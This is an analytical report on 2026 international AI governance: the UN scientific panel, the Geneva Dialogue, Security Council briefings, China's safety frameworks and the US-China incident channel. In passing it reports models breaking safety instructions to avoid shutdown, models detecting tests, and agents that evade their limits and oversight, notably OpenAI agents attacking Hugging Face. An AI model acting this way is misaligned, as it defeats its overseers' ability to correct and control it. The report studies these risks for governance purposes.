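In some of these chapters, the panel gives the benefits as much space as the dangers. It describes an AI system that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The system worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48 percent, but the students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided that problem.

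The AI panel uses ordinary wording and footnotes to convey the strength of its evidence. It has no formal scale like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches labels such as "high confidence" to its findings. Readers must often look up the cited study to learn whether a claim rests on one laboratory experiment or on years of data. The AI panel does list seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and productivity, the danger that it will help people make biological weapons, and whether existing governance measures work.

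Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed claims needed the most evidence to be included. She also described them as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. According to the published disclaimer, however, the members only broadly agree, and nobody has to endorse every point.

The panel's report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that more than 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60 percent, applies only to the United States, and is based on a comparison with 1940. The mistake is small, but it is in the part ministers are most likely to read.

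### Loss of control and safeguards

The panel considers AI agents a "step change" for governance and gives three main reasons to worry about losing control of them. No scientific method can guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and some agents have already failed to do so. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel also warns that leading models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

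Automated AI research could make the problem worse. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. But on one set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human experts at jobs of up to two hours and succeeded less often at eight-hour jobs. The panel regards those results as a minimum because models have improved since.

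The panel's main complaint about safeguards is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Developers largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent specialists assess to a common standard. It also says that developers of closed models have the greatest ability to prevent misuse, though still not enough, and that developers have almost no such ability once anyone can download their models.

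The panel describes possible improvements, including more realistic tests, deeper access to models for trusted evaluators, and reporting of incidents after release. It is skeptical of simply adding a human reviewer at the end of an agent's work, or at every step. People are more useful where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or needs ethical judgment. Nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

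Ten days after publication, OpenAI's agents began the most intense phase of their attack on Hugging Face. The panel had described most elements of the attack: agents that disregard limits, several agents working together, and oversight that fails to detect the problem. A UN-backed scientific panel later called for stronger protections in response to the breach, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026).

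Such a call is hard to reconcile with a mandate not to prescribe policy, which the July report already strains in places. The panel effectively makes a recommendation when it writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate how platforms and AI systems influence people, instead of policing individual posts. Bengio defended the mandate at the launch, saying that policy advice would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He is probably right about the danger, and the panel would be less exposed to American criticism if it followed the mandate more strictly.

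### The Geneva Dialogue

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Ressa answered that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where governments would meet for the Dialogue. But the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to prescribe. Governments use it to discuss cooperation and compare experience, and its two co-chairs then write a summary.

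The first full session took place on July 6 and 7, 2026, immediately before the AI for Good summit, a UN technology fair. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups took part (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). More than 30 of the panel's members planned to attend, according to the United Nations (2026).

The co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, had spoken beforehand about the gap between rich and poor countries. Tammsaar said that AI could be a "great equalizer", but that two countries had nearly all the frontier developers and others feared falling too far behind to catch up. López pointed out that some states still lacked basic connectivity.

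Governments brought different priorities to the Dialogue. The United States had already rejected the whole exercise, while China had urged the panel to make capacity-building its core issue. In Geneva, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines, meaning uses of AI that all countries would ban, are the hardest of these to reconcile with the American position.

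IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that participants stressed science-based cooperation, but it mentions no new commitment by any government. That is a small result, although a first meeting with no mandate to negotiate could hardly have produced more.

The second session, in New York in May 2027, could go a little further than the first. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These would not be binding, but they would be the first text on AI governance that governments agreed through the Dialogue. The panel will present its next annual report at the session, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

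### Two scientific assessments

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The two projects examine much of the same research and avoid formal policy advice, but they differ in who asked for them, who writes them and how much they cover.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley Park asked for it, and Britain commissioned it | The General Assembly created it by resolution |
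| Writers | More than 30 experts, mainly from universities, institutes and non-profits | 40 experts from 37 countries, including industry figures |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Can nominate candidates and vote on the final list |
| Subjects | Since 2026, emerging risks from the most capable systems | Benefits and risks in seven domains |
| Audience | Published ahead of each AI summit | Presented each year at the Global Dialogue |

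The safety report is more useful to an official who must decide how to test a frontier model, because it can devote a whole chapter to a question that the UN panel covers in a paragraph. The UN panel is better placed to persuade a government that has never hosted an AI laboratory, because the General Assembly voted for its members, who include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Senegal and Uganda.

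The panel also notes harms that a report on frontier risk would probably leave out. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a translation system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. A clinic that relies on such a system faces a more immediate danger from this kind of error than from a model that copies itself.

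The UN panel cites the safety report for some of its central claims, including that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not always independent confirmation of a claim.

Having Bengio lead both the UN panel and the safety report helps avoid duplication, but it makes his views unusually influential. He speaks publicly about extreme risks in stronger terms than either report uses. Ressa and the 38 other panel members limit what he can put into the UN text, and the safety report has its own writers and reviewers. Still, a different co-chair in his place would make it easier to answer critics who think one school of thought dominates international advice on AI.

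### The Security Council

The Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in December 2024, and South Korea led a debate in September 2025.

French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting of September 23, 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, an unnamed European diplomat said that the meeting's main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, and that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

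Three chief executives spoke to the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued for open models. He said his company had used AI to defend itself, and that attacks might increasingly come from proprietary systems while defenders relied on open ones.

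Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists four:

- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify what developers claim;
- international reporting of serious safety incidents.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, however they are made, but it has no inspectors. A new agreement would therefore be useful mainly for the checks it added. Incident reporting would be the easiest of the four to start, because states could exchange warnings without agreeing on how to regulate a model.

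The governments then restated their differences. Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that companies could not be left to protect the public and cited Britain's plans for the G20. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He wanted countries to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice.

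Bengio also briefed the Council and told its members that the dangers were "real and imminent". His panel can tell the Council how reliable an AI agent is in civilian work, but its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot examine the diplomat's question about algorithms and war. Member states left military AI to separate UN talks on weapons. As a result, the Council has no standing scientific body that covers both civilian and military systems.

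### The American objection

President Trump told the Assembly the day before the briefing that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His government's representative had made a more detailed case in February, citing sovereignty and saying that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.

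Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, so the objection is wrong about what they are. The panel is not even allowed to recommend a rule, and no company has to give it information. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. Guterres wants red lines, and the 2027 consultations could give governments a list of priorities on which to build a treaty.

A better argument for American caution than the one about core missions is that a country with no frontier developer has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States, which has most of them. A majority could therefore support rules that cost its own economies nothing. American officials can also point out that the UN gives equal standing to governments that use AI to watch and censor their citizens.

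Developing countries answer that they bear the consequences of decisions they had no part in. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair say in shaping AI's future. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Kratsios's advice to build national institutions is sound, but a government with few specialists and no access to the models cannot follow it soon.

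These countries' focus on access to AI could push severe risks off the agenda, as happened at the summit in New Delhi. The panel gives a reason to address access and risk together, arguing that a country that depends on foreign models it cannot inspect may gain access to AI and still lose control over the safeguards. Help with testing would address both concerns and fit Kratsios's call for national expertise.

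### The pace of a universal body

Critics of a UN role can point to the UN's slow pace. More than two and a half years passed between the creation of the advisory body and the panel's first report. Negotiating the resolution took nearly a year of that time, and choosing the panel's members took almost six months more. By contrast, the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had an interim scientific report by the following May.

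The scientists worked quickly, holding more than 60 meetings online and one in person, and finishing within about three months of their first meeting. Most of the delay came from states, which suggests that the panel can keep up reasonably well now that it exists. It can also publish a brief on a new danger without waiting for the annual report.

The Dialogue is slower by design. Its first session ended four days before the worst of the Hugging Face attack, and the next is ten months away. A yearly meeting of 193 states could not decide in time whether to delay a model that its developer wants to release next week, and nobody has asked the Dialogue to make such decisions. The Security Council can meet within hours in an emergency, but the United States and China can each veto any order against their own developers.

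The UN's procedures are slow but bring some stability. Resolution 79/325 fixes the Dialogue's subjects, including safe systems and human oversight, and its meeting places up to 2027, whereas the AI summits depend on each host's priorities. But according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments in July, "Do not wait," warning that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have.

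Despite its three-year terms, the panel's future is uncertain. The resolution provided no new money, so the panel relies on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic fund. Guterres, the panel's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027 and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

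## China and its talks with the United States

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use the technology. But none of the UN's AI bodies can relay an urgent warning between governments. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. They also began a dialogue on AI, led by the officials who handle their trade disputes.

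### Binding rules for public services

China regulated generative AI before the European Union did. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures for companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says some companies must complete a security assessment and file details with regulators before launch. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators may also inspect the training data and algorithms.

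The measures mainly address politically forbidden content, discrimination, false information, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. A February 2024 standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. This can show whether a chatbot avoids banned subjects, but it doesn't test whether the model can break into a computer network.

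Regulators can order a company to correct its service, and they can suspend the service. China has a compulsory check before release, which the United States and Britain lack. But the measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public. A Chinese company would not have to make a filing for a model like the unreleased OpenAI one behind the Hugging Face breach while it kept the model inside the company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators have the same access as employees while a model is in training. According to Zhao, neither Chinese rules nor American law gives evaluators such a role.

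### Guidance on the gravest risks

China addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published the first version in September 2024. It covered flaws in models and data as well as harm from their use, and raised the possibility that AI could one day copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control.

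China released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) reports that it kept the structure of the first version but classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the project, and two organizations under it released the text. Carnegie notes that the framework is not binding but could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations.

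TC260 has since released a third version of its framework. According to The Indian Express, it names three dangers: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. So Chinese officials and American researchers now worry about many of the same failures. However, the framework does not give outside evaluators a legal right to continuing access during training. China's binding rules are strongest on chatbots' public output and much weaker on models' behavior before release.

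### The governance initiative and the Shanghai organization

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, two weeks before China attended the Bletchley Park summit. The initiative calls for human control of AI, testing according to the level of risk, and measures to keep the technology from terrorists and organized criminals. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' development. American limits on chip sales are an obvious target, though the initiative does not name the United States.

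China has no single state testing institute like Britain's. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international discussions. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign testing institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it cannot regulate developers.

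China's most ambitious project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organization is outside the UN system, according to *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026).

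The agreement commits the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report mentions no power for WAICO to test models or give orders to companies. António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

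In Shanghai the next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to remain under human control, and opposed defining national security too broadly or putting one country's security above that of others. The offer of training will appeal to governments that found the early AI summits too focused on rich countries' concerns. But WAICO has no authority over American developers, so China still needed to deal with Washington directly.

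### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after unofficial meetings had laid the groundwork. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point to discussions that the American think tank the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua center had held since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI.

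The talks produced no joint statement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council, says the American side brought technical experts to discuss safety while the Chinese side concentrated on export controls. He concluded that China was not negotiating in good faith and mainly wanted to catch up, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). McGuire's account gives only the American side, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably have regarded the chip controls as the most important AI issue between the countries.

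On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement did not provide for inspections, but it covered one clearly defined decision that neither leader had much reason to give to a machine. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report published in The Standard.

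### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, put AI on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that Chinese models would match it in six to twelve months. Each government could therefore expect the other, and eventually criminals, to have such a model.

On the flight home on May 15, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following week Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

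### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 to prepare for Xi's state visit. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the discussion of AI had not included export controls, according to *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News. If so, McGuire's complaint about the Biden-era talks did not apply to this round.

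The first session of the dialogue took place during the trade consultations of September 20–23. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry for this, and Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) also reported that the meeting had happened. Some later articles described the session planned for November as the first, but the White House fact sheet supports China's account because it says "the next exchange" would take place by November.

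Each government then issued its own announcement of the dialogue and the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

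Bessent and He lead the dialogue within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have access to their presidents and already meet regularly, which is an advantage over a separate meeting of technical experts. But a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks, and the countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

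The two governments also describe the dialogue's purpose differently. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN at the center, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. They can still exchange warnings despite this disagreement, but it would become an obstacle if either proposed common rules.

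### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable.

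Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies. The best-known result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day and called one of the major achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks.

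The accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen summits differ as follows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; both sides agreed to use the term | A dialogue on "artificial intelligence" |
| Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Testing practices | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods | An exchange of views on risks and benefits |
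| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", in Trump's words | Xi wanted both countries to prevent security risks |

The first two lines are based on written announcements that match in substance. Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence" after the White House announced that both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The difference is mostly symbolic, because the American government applies the new term to AI in general. But it shows that China may not describe or apply a joint decision in the way the United States announces it.

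Evidence for the other three lines is weaker. Bessent's remark about testing was a forecast in a speech. The Chinese announcements of the dialogue refer more broadly to AI's risks and benefits. That topic could include testing, but the announcements don't commit anyone to it.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quotation is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention weapons or armed forces. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better documented because both governments published it.

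The phrase "minimum guardrails" has the least support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which doesn't attribute it to any official or document. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump used the phrase "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on November 20. The White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked for further comment on the agreement. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose paraphrase or a translation, and these sources don't support reading it as the title of an agreement.

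Both summits therefore left announcements and officials' remarks on AI. Neither government has presented the results as a treaty or a signed joint text.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two sides have held at least one session of the dialogue, in September. On November 21, 聯合新聞網 reported that they had confirmed the next session for November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. Because the report predates the planned session, it does not show that the session took place.

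It is unclear whether the channel is working. The governments agreed in September to establish it, and Bessent described the same agreement in a November speech. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced an alert sent through it.

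The governments have also not explained which incidents are serious enough to report through the channel or what a notice should contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent's first proposal covered threats to national security, but the fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents". OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified as a national security threat, since the victim was a private company. If the channel covers any SI incident, the United States might have had to decide whether the earlier intrusion into an Australian health website was worth reporting to China.

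### Chip controls and Trump's APEC speech

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions include chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This addresses a weakness in controls on sales, which is that a Chinese developer can train a model on chips in a third country without importing any.

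The H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers could buy with a license. Bessent said that few had ordered it and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. The low demand may mean that the controls are preserving an American advantage, or that they are encouraging China to build its own supply. Nvidia, which favors the second explanation, reported that exclusion from the Chinese data-center market had helped its competitors gain customers and software developers. But Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it wants to sell more chips.

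The controls still allow the countries to exchange warnings, but they make candor riskier. If China admitted that one of its models had escaped from a test, American officials could cite the admission as a reason for tighter restrictions. Bessent has already called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also claimed, wrongly, that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". American models were behind the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026.

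At the APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also said AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Shortly afterward, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

These positions are consistent if Trump accepts an arrangement between two governments but rejects an international regulator. A channel for warnings would fit that position, but a shared rule about which models a company may release probably would not, because it would limit American developers whatever the governments called it. Trump told Fox that he would not accept regulations that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

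### Why rivals might warn each other

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese port, Chinese technicians would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect the US government. If the company noticed, it could tell officials in Washington, who could warn Beijing, identify the agent and help stop it. The warning would reduce the danger of retaliation for an accident. It would help even if the two governments distrusted each other on every other subject, because both would want to avoid a conflict neither had chosen.

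Economic dependence gives the two governments another reason to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the argument that a cyberattack stopping much of China's manufacturing could have global effects comparable to those of the Covid-19 pandemic. They also point to a test in which the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to help make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Once anyone can download such a model, its developer's government cannot protect other countries just by supervising the company. MacCarthy and Schonander want the governments to begin by developing a common understanding of dangers and countermeasures, without negotiating specific outcomes.

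Countries need less trust to share warnings than to limit weapons. A country that receives a warning can check its own networks, and ignoring a false alarm may do it little harm. A country that conceals an incident gains little if the victim later traces the attack. These are good reasons to start with warnings, although a government could still send a misleading one to learn how the other side responds.

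Governments can use the channel to share only what they know, and the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for 83 days. No general federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to the federal government. An official in charge of the channel could therefore learn of an escape from the press or from the Chinese side. A domestic duty to report would probably speed up the channel more than a better telephone line would.

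### Verification and military AI

The Shenzhen understanding is much harder to verify than a warning. Bessent described it in three ways during one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during an operation that a general had approved would seem to break the first version, might satisfy the second and would satisfy the third.

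Even a clear rule would not settle what "involved" means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary. He argued that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target would be involved but could hardly check the machine's recommendation.

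The United States is also expanding military AI. On September 30 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the military's AI and drones. The plan does not contradict Bessent's narrowest version, since people could still order each operation. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed them. A law could impose a duty on American commanders that an unwritten understanding does not, but it would not bind China.

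Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on November 28. An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from the outside whether a person or a program selected a target. Records of each decision might help, but they would contain military secrets, and a government could alter them before showing them to a rival. Even without reliable verification, the understanding may influence planning in both armed forces.

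Accusations over technology weaken trust further. American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have copied American systems through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China denies this and has threatened to respond if Washington acts against Chinese companies. McGuire may be right to doubt Chinese motives, but those doubts are a stronger argument against sharing advanced models or detailed methods of attack than against sharing warnings. The two countries could also compare ways to seal a test environment without revealing much of commercial or military value.

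Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could define an incident, test the channel and name the offices that will answer an alert without settling their dispute over chips there.
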